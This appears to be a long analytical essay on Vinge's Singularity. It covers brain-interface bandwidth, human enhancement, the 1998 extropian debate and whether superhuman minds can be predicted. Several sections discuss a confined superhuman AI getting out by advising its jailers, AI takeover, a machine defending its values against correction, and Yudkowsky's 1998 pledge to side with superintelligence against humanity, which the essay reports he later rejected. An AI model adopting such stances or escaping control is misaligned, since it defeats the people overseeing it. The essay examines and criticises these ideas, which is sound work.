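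Vinge hoped that amplified people could keep some control, but people who rely on a good AI assistant may be least watchful when it makes a serious mistake, which is when a safety supervisor matters most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another study, recruiters with a better AI examined résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

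### How fast are brain interfaces?

Brain implants have reached 100 bits per second, Vinge's figure for a simple link, only in animals. In October 2026, Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, reported that a participant had controlled a cursor by thought at 11.32 bits per second (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга*), about a ninth of Vinge's figure.

In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) report much higher rates for Paradromics' Connexus implant. They played rapid tones to two sheep with implants in the part of the brain that processes sound. A program then tried to identify each tone from the brain signals, and the researchers calculated how much information its guesses contained. The sheep didn't have to intend or say anything, so the test measures how much the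 implant can read rather than how fast a patient could communicate through it.

| Link | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Neuralink cursor, one person (2026) | 11.32 |
| Human speech written out as text | About 40 |
| Vinge's simple link | 100 |
| Connexus, two sheep (2025) | About 202 and 230 |
| Vinge's optic-nerve link | About 1,000,000 |

The figure for speech comes from Paradromics' *Think Fast*. Even the better sheep result is more than 4,000 times slower than Vinge's optic-nerve link. Connexus also reads signals from the brain, whereas Vinge's link would have sent signals into it.

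Vinge was right that a slow link could greatly help people who can't speak or move. Patients have benefited from implants that transmit well below 100 bits per second. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who used an implant on his own every day for two years and worked full time. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that its first human participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

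For healthy people, a faster link may not help much. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, ten times Vinge's figure, and that the brain has a large region ready to process them. In a 2025 paper, *The unbearable slowness of being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on only about 10 bits per second, whether typing or playing a video game. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink's cursor is now faster than that of able-bodied users. If so, the implant already roughly matches the hand, and the speed at which users decide what to do would soon limit the benefit of a faster link.

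### Enhancing people before building superhuman machines

Some of the people most afraid of superhuman AI now want to make humans more intelligent first. Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose an international halt to AI development, have suggested using the time to enhance people, in the hope that some of them could work out how to build a superhuman mind safely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, compared methods of enhancement in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) and considers changing the genes of future children the most promising. Musk instead wants people to join with AI through brain interfaces so that it does not leave them behind. The limits on human speed are a particular problem for his plan.

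The most developed genetic method is embryo selection, in which parents using IVF use genetic predictions to choose among embryos. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points, given a much better predictor than anyone then had. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the likely gain with existing predictors at about 2.5 points.

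A modest rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child gained 11.5 points, about one in 78 would exceed that level, more than nine times as many. A gain of 2.5 points would not quite double the number.

The main objection is that children selected as embryos would grow up too late to help unless AI progress slows a great deal or governments halt it. An embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born around September 2027 and turn 25 in 2052, 22 years after the end of Vinge's window. Editing embryos could produce larger gains, but the children would take just as long to grow up, and many countries forbid the practice.

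Enhancing adults would avoid the wait. In a December 2023 essay, *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, two writers using the names GeneSmith and kman proposed editing large numbers of genes in living brain cells. Nobody has done anything close to this. The treatment would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons and make hundreds of changes in each with very few errors. Even then, the edits might have little effect, because some of the relevant genes may act mainly while the brain is growing.

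Critics can also doubt that more intelligent people would make the world safer. Such people might build dangerous AI sooner, especially if companies paid them more for that than for safety research. Von Neumann was about as intelligent as anyone, and he helped design the atomic bomb. Intelligence is no more reliable a sign of benevolence in people than in machines. The sinister elite is also a concern, because rich parents would probably be the first to buy the best treatment, and wide access could take another generation.

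The strongest reply is that enhanced people would still be people. Most would presumably keep ordinary human affections, which nobody can assume a new kind of machine would have. A person with ten or twenty extra IQ points would also fall within the range of intelligence that societies already know how to live with. But this reassurance applies to modest enhancement, and Vinge was writing about superhuman minds. The further a person moved beyond the human range, the harder it would be to predict their behavior from how other people have behaved.

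Genetic enhancement does have one safety advantage over AI. It is slow, so parents and doctors could see how one generation turned out before going further with the next. But this advantage would be useful only if AI were halted until at least the 2050s, and the halt would have to be kept in force by people of ordinary intelligence.

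## What did the extropians make of the warnings?

The extropians debated the Singularity for years, but they focused mostly on how fast it would come and whether anyone could predict what would follow. The best record of their views is the discussion Robin Hanson organised in 1998. Four of its thirteen commentators argued about danger to humans, and none argued about confining a superhuman mind.

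### The Singularity before 1998

The movement's magazine, *Extropy*, ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. Reboil's *Extropy* lists about 175 titles from all but the first issue. Only two, for an article on wormholes and an interview with David Ross, mention the Singularity. Uploading (moving a person's mind into a computer), nanotechnology, digital cash and life extension each appear more often. Articles can discuss the Singularity without naming it in their titles, so the list shows only that it was rarely a headline subject.

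Many of the movement's new words first appeared in the magazine, and Max More collected them in a glossary. In the version he posted to the email list in December, More (2001) defined the Singularity as a time when "our self-guided evolutionary development" speeds up so much that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. He credited the term to Vinge but did not mention danger. His wording also implies that people control the process, whereas Vinge expected it to escape their control.

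The glossary includes "disasterbation", a word David Krieger coined in 1993, the year of Vinge's NASA talk. It means idly fantasising about catastrophes without asking how likely they are or how to prevent them. Vinge went through the possible remedies one by one, so his warnings were not idle in this sense. Still, in a movement that listed "dynamic optimism" among its values, the joke must have made warnings easier to dismiss.

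Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, was the most enthusiastic advocate of the Singularity on the email list. In November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* a web essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He also wanted to write a form letter for outsiders. In a passage that Hal Finney quoted in reply, Yudkowsky argued that the idea of the Singularity would spread faster than extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to grasp.

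Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, thought the strong version of the idea might be more cultish than extropianism. Yudkowsky wanted it to reach most of the human race, and Sullivan asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond. He objected that the claims were exaggerated, but did not suggest the Singularity might be dangerous.

Some members did worry about that. In December 1996 one of them wrote that, with an IQ of 160, he already found much of humanity annoying, and that he could not imagine how patient an AI with an IQ of 1,600 would have to be to avoid starting Armageddon. Yudkowsky (1996), in *SI*, compared him to a clergyman who had described Heaven as a city of diamond with walls 396,000 times higher than the Great Wall of China. Both men had taken something familiar and multiplied it. The comparison is a good answer to the fear of an irritable machine, but a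 machine that never gets annoyed could still do great harm.

The magazine and these few messages may also give too narrow a picture. *A double feature on the extropians* describes reading through the list's archive and being surprised by how much of the present debate about AI and existential risk the extropians had already covered in 1996.

### Thirteen commentaries

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test the idea, so he asked people to discuss Vinge's version of it. In August, Hanson (1998) told the list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had invited 34 people, including himself, to write up to 1,500 words each on what Vinge had written. He put the thirteen replies on the web, and Vinge answered them by the beginning of September.

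The open debate ran from 6 to 19 September. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every list message with "singularity" in its subject line. He asked readers to nominate other people's good posts for a published selection. Vinge had warned Hanson that he might answer slowly or briefly because of the start of the university term.

The table shows which of five subjects each commentator discussed. "Argues" means he gave a reason for a view, and "mentions" means he only touched on the subject. Confinement includes physical isolation and rules built into the mind, and intelligence amplification (IA) includes uploading.

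| Commentator | Speed | Unknowability | Danger to humans | Confinement | IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Benford | Argues | Mentions | – | – | – |
| David Brin | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | – | Mentions |
| Damien Broderick | Mentions | Argues | – | – | Mentions |
| Nick Bostrom | Argues | Argues | Argues | – | Mentions |
| Alexander Chislenko | Argues | Argues | Mentions | – | Mentions |
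| Robin Hanson | Argues | Argues | – | – | Argues |
| Peter McCluskey | Argues | – | – | – | – |
| Max More | Argues | Mentions | – | – | Argues |
| Michael Nielsen | – | Argues | Argues | – | – |
| Mitchell Porter | Mentions | – | – | – | Mentions |
| Anders Sandberg | Argues | – | Argues | – | Mentions |
| Damien Sullivan | Mentions | Argues | Mentions | – | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Argues | Argues | Argues | Argues (rules only) | Argues |
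| **Number who argue** | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Another reader might move a few entries between "argues" and "mentions", but none of the commentators discusses physical confinement. Prisoners appear only in a comparison by the Australian writer Broderick, who likened people who accept death to captives too timid to attempt an escape.

Yudkowsky was also the only one to compare the safety of AI and IA, and he favoured AI. He expected the first enhanced humans to bring a turbulent period, perhaps a generation long, with a threat of nanotechnological war that would make nuclear annihilation "look sane". He thought that going straight to a self-improving AI would avoid this period. Vinge hoped for a slow transition so that people would have time to plan, but Yudkowsky thought the delay would increase the risk that they would destroy themselves.

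The science-fiction writers Benford and Brin worried mainly about other dangers. Benford thought superhumans would have to protect themselves from the envy of ordinary people, on whom they would still depend for physical power. Brin worried about the spread of nuclear and biological weapons, and believed a Singularity was likely, partly because he found the alternative "too awful to accept". But he also asked whether artificial successors would make people obsolete, and whether designers could make them think of themselves as human.

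Brin had listed the Singularity and self-destruction as separate possible futures. Vinge replied that his version of the Singularity did not, unfortunately, rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". A Singularity might therefore keep people from destroying themselves with their weapons but still kill them.

Many extropians also compared the risk with ordinary death. Max More was still doing so in an online debate in January 2026, where he stressed that everyone alive is already dying and that advanced AI could help prevent it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). The argument has some force for a person deciding only for themselves. Someone of 70 might reasonably accept a one in five chance of dying now in return for a four in five chance of living for centuries. But after an extinction nobody would be born, and it would also kill children with most of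 their lives ahead of them, on whose behalf the 70-year-old has no right to accept the risk.

### What the tally can show

Hanson's discussion shows which arguments some prominent people thought worth making in 1998, but not what proportion of extropians feared superhuman minds. *The Extropian Creed* puts the magazine's readership at several thousand subscribers. Hanson chose 34 people, not all of them extropians, and only 13 of the 34 wrote a commentary.

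The silence on confinement is particularly weak evidence. If one extropian in ten would have discussed it, thirteen picked at random would all leave it out about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). These thirteen were also not a random sample. Drexler, whose proposal Vinge had criticised in the passage on confinement, was invited but didn't contribute. Good and Moravec didn't contribute either. Moravec might have changed the tone, since *The Extropian Creed* associates him with the view that future robots will not care about the fate of humans.

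The commentators may also have left confinement out because they agreed with Vinge that it wouldn't work. When the list did discuss it, in December 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that basically nothing he could do would hold even a mild superhuman, including locking it in an isolated computer with only a text terminal.

Hanson's own interests shaped the open debate. On its second day, he wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him about unknowability, so the central issue was now speed. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but that Vinge expected this within a few years of their arrival. In the fifteen posts that Hanson later published, nobody argues that superhuman minds might wipe people out. Porter comes closest, in a joke announcing that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin, with the result that it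 was uncertain whether a superintelligence would leave humans alone.

By 16 September, Hanson had given up. He conceded that he had been wrong to expect a focused discussion, because Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that superhumans would bring big changes. Yudkowsky, who thought Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, told Hanson that he wanted to discuss "*Earth's* Singularity" because facts about Earth were easier to get at than facts about Vinge.

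### More's Surge

More was sure that human-level AI would come and thought it would be easy to speed up, but he doubted that it would then quickly become superhuman in kind. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. A faster AI could do more thinking, but so can people when they divide a problem among many researchers. He thought extra speed would not make much difference without better ideas about what intelligence is.

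More also expected the rest of the world to slow a superintelligence down. It would need money, experimental results, and the cooperation of companies and people who work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He summed up his view as "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought superintelligence would probably come from closer integration of people and machines, and that its effects would build up over years or decades.

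He did not discuss whether a superintelligence might harm anyone, apart from a closing joke that he would treat all computers with respect in case he was wrong. His argument is relevant to Vinge's warnings because a gradual change would give people time to notice trouble, which is why Vinge hoped for one.

Hanson supported More's view on the speed of progress. He noted that engineers had worked with better and better computers for decades without any acceleration in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The engineers had become more capable, but their design problems had also become harder.

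During the open debate, he applied this to a calculation from Yudkowsky's web essay. In the calculation, researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then computers take over the research. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, at the end of which the speed is infinite.

This depends on each doubling taking the same amount of work. If each one takes *k* times as much work as the last, it takes *k*/2 times as long, because the computers are working twice as fast. For any *k* below 2, the whole series takes 2/(1 − *k*/2) years:

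| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | What happens |
|---|---|
| The same (*k* = 1) | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | One doubling every 2 years, with no runaway |
| More than twice as much | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

Hanson was right that harder problems can prevent a runaway, but Moore's law doesn't show that they will. Its steady pace means the work grew about as fast as the engineers' capacity to do it. That capacity probably didn't double every two years, so *k* may have been well below 2. But real computers can't reach infinite speed, and the sum also assumes they do the whole job, including building the factories. More's brakes would apply here.

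Yudkowsky answered that the calculation only illustrated positive feedback and that he did not think the scenario plausible. His actual forecast was that, given computing power equal to a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

More's brakes are better at slowing a superintelligence than at making it safe. If it needs people's money and cooperation, it has a reason to be useful to them, and they have a reason to help it. The confined mind in Vinge's essay got out similarly, by giving the people who held it advice they wanted. Competing companies might give a profitable machine more and more authority for years without anyone deciding to put it in charge.

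### Minds that do not take over

Nielsen thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would become a "Dominant AI", which he defined as one that seizes control of every area in which humans care about being in charge. He remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. A very intelligent being might have neither the wish nor the ability to run everyone else's life.

His other example was bacteria. Both humans and bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that people barely use, and have little reason to interfere with the rest. People might even use the machines, as they have used the *Penicillium* fungus.

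Vinge found this plausible and added that people might not recognise such a creation as a mind and might instead take it for another force of nature. He also mentioned a scenario from Moravec in which unmodified humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition goes on everywhere else.

Feynman's example shows that very intelligent people don't always want power. But others do run for President, and if there were many superhuman minds, a single ambitious one could cause trouble. *Penicillium* is a less reassuring example than Nielsen intended. People value the fungus because it makes a substance that kills bacteria, so of his three kinds of organism, people and the fungus get along well, but the bacteria die in large numbers. A mind with no interest in ruling people could still harm them by using the land, energy or materials they needed.

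Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, asked whether one small group could use a new technology to gain unlimited power over everyone else. He thought this unlikely and listed demanding conditions for it. The technology would have to be unstoppable, even by simple measures such as hiding or infiltration. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, and able to detect every attempt. The owner would also have to be willing to use it, despite the risk that desperate groups would strike back irrationally.

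Nuclear weapons failed this test, because the United States could not stop other countries from developing them. Sandberg expected superintelligence to fail it too, since rival groups would be doing similar research and building their own prototypes. A small group would also struggle to lead in every field, because modern technology needs many kinds of specialist. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing on its own was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

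Much of this depends on how quickly a superintelligence could work. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949. If a superintelligence could do as much in a few days as a country's scientists do in four years, a rival would have to be only days behind. The estimate of group size is also less reliable for minds that can be copied. A nation has to raise and train its specialists, but with enough computers, the owner of one capable AI could run a million copies of it and train them in different fields.

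Sandberg also drew hope from the economic law of comparative advantage, by which even a very advanced group can gain by trading with a less advanced one. Suppose that in an hour a superhuman mind can design ten machines or write one poem, while a person can design one machine or write one poem. To write a poem, the superhuman gives up ten machine designs, but the person gives up only one. If the person trades a poem for five of the superhuman's designs, both gain, even though the superhuman is at least as good at both tasks.

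The law shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. If a farm would be worth more to the superhuman as a site for computers, the poet might not be able to pay the rent. The law also assumes that the stronger side will trade for what it wants even when it could take it.

Vinge agreed with much of what Sandberg wrote about the spread of technology but doubted that ordinary economics would keep limiting growth. Sandberg had argued that technology few people can afford is less profitable, which slows its development. Vinge answered that as the Singularity approached, people would have to ask "just who (or what)" was receiving the profits. Machines that bought from one another would not need many human customers. He suggested lasting technological unemployment as one sign of this change.

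Vinge's reply to Sandberg also included the race between two military programmes, which Vinge thought might end in extinction. This danger doesn't depend on Sandberg's conditions being met. Even if neither state can achieve lasting dominance, each may believe that the other is about to and take a terrible risk to get there first. If Sandberg was right that nobody could win such a race, that would help only if both governments knew it.

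### Park benches and the true good

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a superintelligence would value. Bostrom expected it to keep whatever fundamental values its creators gave it. He thought it was a mistake to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and adopt a worthier goal, because that is at most a tendency of human psychology, which a machine need not share. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

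Intelligence would help the machine make park benches but would give it no reason to stop. This idea is an early version of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named 14 years later, and it contradicts the inference that an intelligent machine would be benevolent.

Bostrom was still fairly optimistic. He thought a superintelligence would have unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build the bench-maker. He suggested that people could predict the future by working out what the builders of the first superintelligence would value, because the world would settle into the state that contained as much of the chosen value as possible.

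That prediction is reassuring only if the builders have good values and can pass them on accurately. A dictator's machine might work exactly as he intended, and everyone else would have to live with the result. Giving a machine the wrong goal by mistake also looks easier than Bostrom suggested. A city council that wanted a few hundred park benches might give a very powerful machine a goal that gave it no reason to stop, and the machine could fill the universe with benches. Bostrom did not explain how builders could check for such a mistake, or correct it in a machine that would defend its values.

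Yudkowsky's commentary was the most enthusiastic about the Singularity and the frankest about extinction. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that if the choice was "Us or Them", he was with Them. He did not know whether superintelligences improved the species that created them or took it apart "for spare atoms".

His argument ran as follows:

1. Moral questions have true answers, but people are not intelligent enough to be sure what they are.
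2. A superintelligence would be better at finding those answers, more likely to be influenced by them and better able to act on them.
3. It would therefore think of any sound objection to its own existence or plans, and would change course or shut itself down.
4. So people should create superintelligence even if they cannot say what it will do.

Yudkowsky wrote that if superintelligences exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, given the same intelligence, would agree and commit suicide.

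He admitted that his whole argument depended on its first step. If morality was arbitrary and depended on the observer, he could be "suicidally wrong", though he added that immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. The admission is unusually honest, but it leaves out the other people who would die if he was wrong and had not agreed to take that risk.

It also leaves out a second way he could have been wrong. Step 2 includes the claim that a more intelligent mind is more likely to be influenced by moral truth, which doesn't follow from the existence of moral truth. A swindler may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Similarly, Bostrom's bench-maker could work out all of ethics, in so far as that helped it deal with people, and keep making benches. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that moral truths exist, and 80 per cent sure that a superintelligence would follow them if they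 do, should be only 64 per cent sure that the argument works.

Yudkowsky's trust in moral reasoning also made him oppose built-in rules. Vinge had expected competition to favour machines without such rules, but Yudkowsky thought the rules themselves were dangerous. A machine told to "serve humans" might come to take "humans" to mean robots, or "serve" to mean exterminate, and would then pursue the altered goal as firmly as the original. He wanted the AI to hold every goal for a reason. If its reasoning went wrong, he argued, the goals would collapse and the machine would become inert.

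He was right that a rule is only as reliable as the machine's understanding of its words. His alternative has a similar weakness, because a machine that reasons badly may not notice and may keep acting on its bad conclusions, as people who reason badly usually do.

Vinge did not challenge any of these steps. He wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with the commentary and took this as a reason to judge it carefully. Yudkowsky's pairing of "good" with "inevitable" made him suspicious.

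The combination is persuasive because its proponents can answer doubts about whether the outcome will be good by saying that it is coming anyway, and can answer suggestions that it could be stopped by saying that nobody should want to stop it. Vinge was partly open to the same charge, since his essay argued that the Singularity would happen if it could. But he joined that claim to a warning, which at least gives people a reason to prepare.

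Vinge's suspicion is a reason to check the two claims separately, but it does not show that either is false. He said as much, adding that such a pair of claims is sometimes true. He recommended comparing the scenarios with events as they unfolded and taking part as constructively as possible. He did not comment on Yudkowsky's promise to side with superintelligences against humanity.

Yudkowsky later rejected his own argument, and his 1998 commentary has become harder to find than most of the others. *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted Hanson's discussion in 2013, and a library catalogue credits that version to eight of the thirteen commentators, including More, Nielsen, Sandberg and Bostrom but not Yudkowsky.

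## Can anything be predicted about minds smarter than ours?

If people know what a mind smarter than their own wants, they can often predict that it will succeed, even though they can't say how. Without knowing its goals, they can infer little from its intelligence about whether the outcome will be good. Vinge's unknowability claim is therefore too strong if he meant that nobody can foresee anything, but the milder claim that some things can't be foreseen is still credible.

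### The objections of 1998

The dispute began on the extropians' list two months before the open debate Hanson organised. In July 1998 Dan Clemmensen wrote that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do within the laws of physics. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could. Clemmensen answered that he could look up that method or ask an expert, but that nobody was an expert on superintelligence. When Hanson offered a paper of his own with mathematical predictions, Clemmensen called it well reasoned but objected that it rested on unsupported assumptions about the structure and motives of such minds.

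Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, thought long-range forecasts were dangerous because they gave people the false impression that they could plan sensibly for decades of dramatic growth. Bostrom saw a danger in the opposite view, that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity. If that were true, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell what their actions would lead to. The claim could still be true, since the future might be beyond anyone's control, but his argument is a serious problem for Vinge, who hoped that people could improve the outcome by choosing the initial conditions.

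Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict part of their behaviour. His boldest suggestion was that people could foresee much of the future from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence.

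He accepted that even someone who knew those values might not know what the world would look like. For example, if a superintelligence wanted to maximize pleasure in the universe, people might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, or imagine how it would feel. He allowed that we might be like goldfish in this respect, but thought we could still make useful predictions about the superintelligence's behavior.

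Hanson argued that the goldfish comparison was misleading. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas people can. He thought language had given humans a general ability to grasp new ideas, and that even a very stupid computer program could understand most things if someone explained them in enough detail. Groups of people can also understand things that no member understands alone. He saw little reason to think that new concepts of mind could not be explained to us.

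This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds must be incomprehensible, but it depends on somebody providing the explanation. Even the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero needed researchers to extract its ideas. A superhuman mind might have no interest in explaining itself, or might lie. People can also understand how something works without being able to predict what it will do next, just as most adults understand what a burglar wants but don't know which house he will choose.

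Nielsen pointed out that prediction requires only that some outcomes be more probable than others, not that any be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. Clemmensen had denied that anyone could make even this kind of probabilistic prediction about a superintelligence.

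Nielsen's best examples of limits on superhuman minds came from physics and computer science. If special relativity is correct, a signal that travelled faster than light could carry a message into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People may therefore discover further limits without new physics. Nielsen also described Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing an enormous circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. A computer could solve it in principle, but even modest cases would need far too much time and memory.

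Chaos also limits prediction. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between discs. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown roughly 244 million times, to the size of a disc. A faster mind would do no better, because nobody can measure the ball's starting position to less than an atom's width.

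Limits like these restrict what a superhuman mind can do, but it wouldn't have to exceed any of them to overpower people. Human armies have conquered whole countries while bound by the same laws of physics. Nielsen himself was unsure how much anyone could predict about social, political and economic institutions after the Singularity.

### Insects and old computers

Hal Finney (1998) tried to make the comparison with simpler animals more exact. Insects probably don't understand anything in our sense, so he asked whether their instincts let them predict humans well enough for their own purposes, and he thought they often do. A butterfly avoids large animals, including the people who sometimes try to catch it, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long lived successfully alongside humans. People might likewise make simple, useful predictions about superhuman minds without following their thoughts.

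But insects' instincts can also fail badly around humans. The Rocky Mountain locust once formed some of the largest swarms on record, and it died out around 1900, probably because farmers ploughed up the land where it laid its eggs. The locust's instincts could not have prepared it for farming. Insects that live successfully with humans have had many generations to adapt, and natural selection has removed those that failed. People might not get as many chances to adapt to a superhuman mind.

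Damien Sullivan based his objection on the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan thought that people could act as universal computers too, so a superhuman mind would differ from a human one as a new computer differs from an old one. He saw no evidence of anything that differed from us in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. A post by Hanson records that in July Sullivan had also called it a bit incoherent to use this theory to argue that AI is possible and then assume that the AI will do something beyond it.

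Sullivan's argument is much stronger on what people could eventually understand than on what they could predict in time. A modern computer can carry out a billion simple steps in about a second. A person doing one step a second without a break would need almost 32 years to follow them. *Re: The Singularity*, a post from the same debate, accepts this and compares the slower mind to an old computer trying to break codes that a newer one changes every day, so that each code is out of date by the time the old one breaks it.

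Sullivan also conceded that some ideas might need more memory than a human brain has, and that much faster minds might "swamp us all". If so, even if people could in principle understand everything about superhuman minds, they might not understand them soon enough for it to matter.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge defended only the mild form of his claim and held the strong form as an intuition. In his response, Hanson accepted the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" for progress driven by superhuman minds and granted that future minds might think in ways radically different from ours.

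Some members of the list suggested that the Singularity was more like a horizon. Mike Lorrey argued that it would always lie in the future, because people would see further as their intelligence grew. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it that way, but he preferred "Singularity" for two reasons. He thought the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, whereas "horizon" suggested the kind of change that people had adapted to before. He also doubted that the person who reached the horizon would be the same one who had set out. He wrote that one could describe a child as an enhanced version of a four-cell embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong.

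Lorrey's point does not help ordinary people much, because if only enhanced people can predict what superhuman minds will do, everyone else will have to rely on what the enhanced people tell them.

Vinge still held his intuition in 2008. In an interview with Orban, included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more inclined than most people to think that nobody could see past the Singularity, and added that a goldfish could not understand their interview. He had known Hanson's reply to the goldfish analogy for ten years. Yudkowsky had written in 1998 that "battling analogies" could not resolve the question, and that people needed to discuss a specific design for a mind.

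### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky later made Vinge's idea more precise in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry he wrote for the website Arbital. It begins with a story Vinge told about his early career. Vinge had tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't invent a plan cleverer than any they can think of, but they can still write that such a plan worked.

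Yudkowsky's main example of Vingean uncertainty is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Because Deep Blue played better than its programmers, they could not have predicted every move it would make. If they could, they would have been able to play just as well by making those moves themselves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could be fairly confident that it would beat most people. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less confidence about a mind's actions and more confidence about their result.

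The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, shows how confident someone can be without knowing any moves. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a 400-point rating lead, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game. With an 800-point lead, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A spectator who barely knows the rules can make this forecast. As the lead grows, the spectator becomes surer of the result, even though the weaker player finds the stronger player's moves harder to guess.

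Yudkowsky imagines a second program, RandomBlue, to show that this differs from ordinary ignorance. Before each move, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You have the same expectations about both programs on any single turn, but you should expect very different results from the game. If you give a 5 per cent chance on every turn to moves that look like terrible mistakes, RandomBlue has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one of them over 40 turns (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If Deep Blue makes such a move, you should suspect that it has seen something you missed.

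Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. Even if the proof is right, people may still be able to predict the results of those actions. A machine that designed its own successor would face the same difficulty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that the machine would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what its successor would perceive, think or do.

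Vinge's argument about confinement predicts an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He predicted that a confined superhuman mind would find some advice to give its jailers that would set it free, but he didn't say what the advice would be. If he could have worked that out, the jailers might have too. His prediction is incompatible with the strong unknowability claim, because someone who knows nothing about superhuman minds has no reason to expect one to escape.

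The prediction that a confined superhuman mind would escape also depends on whether it wants to. An Elo rating predicts a player's results only if the player is trying to win. A grandmaster who has secretly bet on her opponent will use her skill to lose without anyone noticing. Likewise, a superhuman mind that wanted to stay confined would use its abilities to stay.

### Where knowledge of its goals could come from

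According to the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer a mind's goals from its intelligence alone. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He argued that a mind could apply this skill to almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi forever. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

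The orthogonality thesis doesn't require morality to be a matter of opinion. Bostrom argued that even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a mind might be superb at planning but lack the ability to understand them fully. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's 1998 argument that a superintelligence would be more likely to follow moral truth. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

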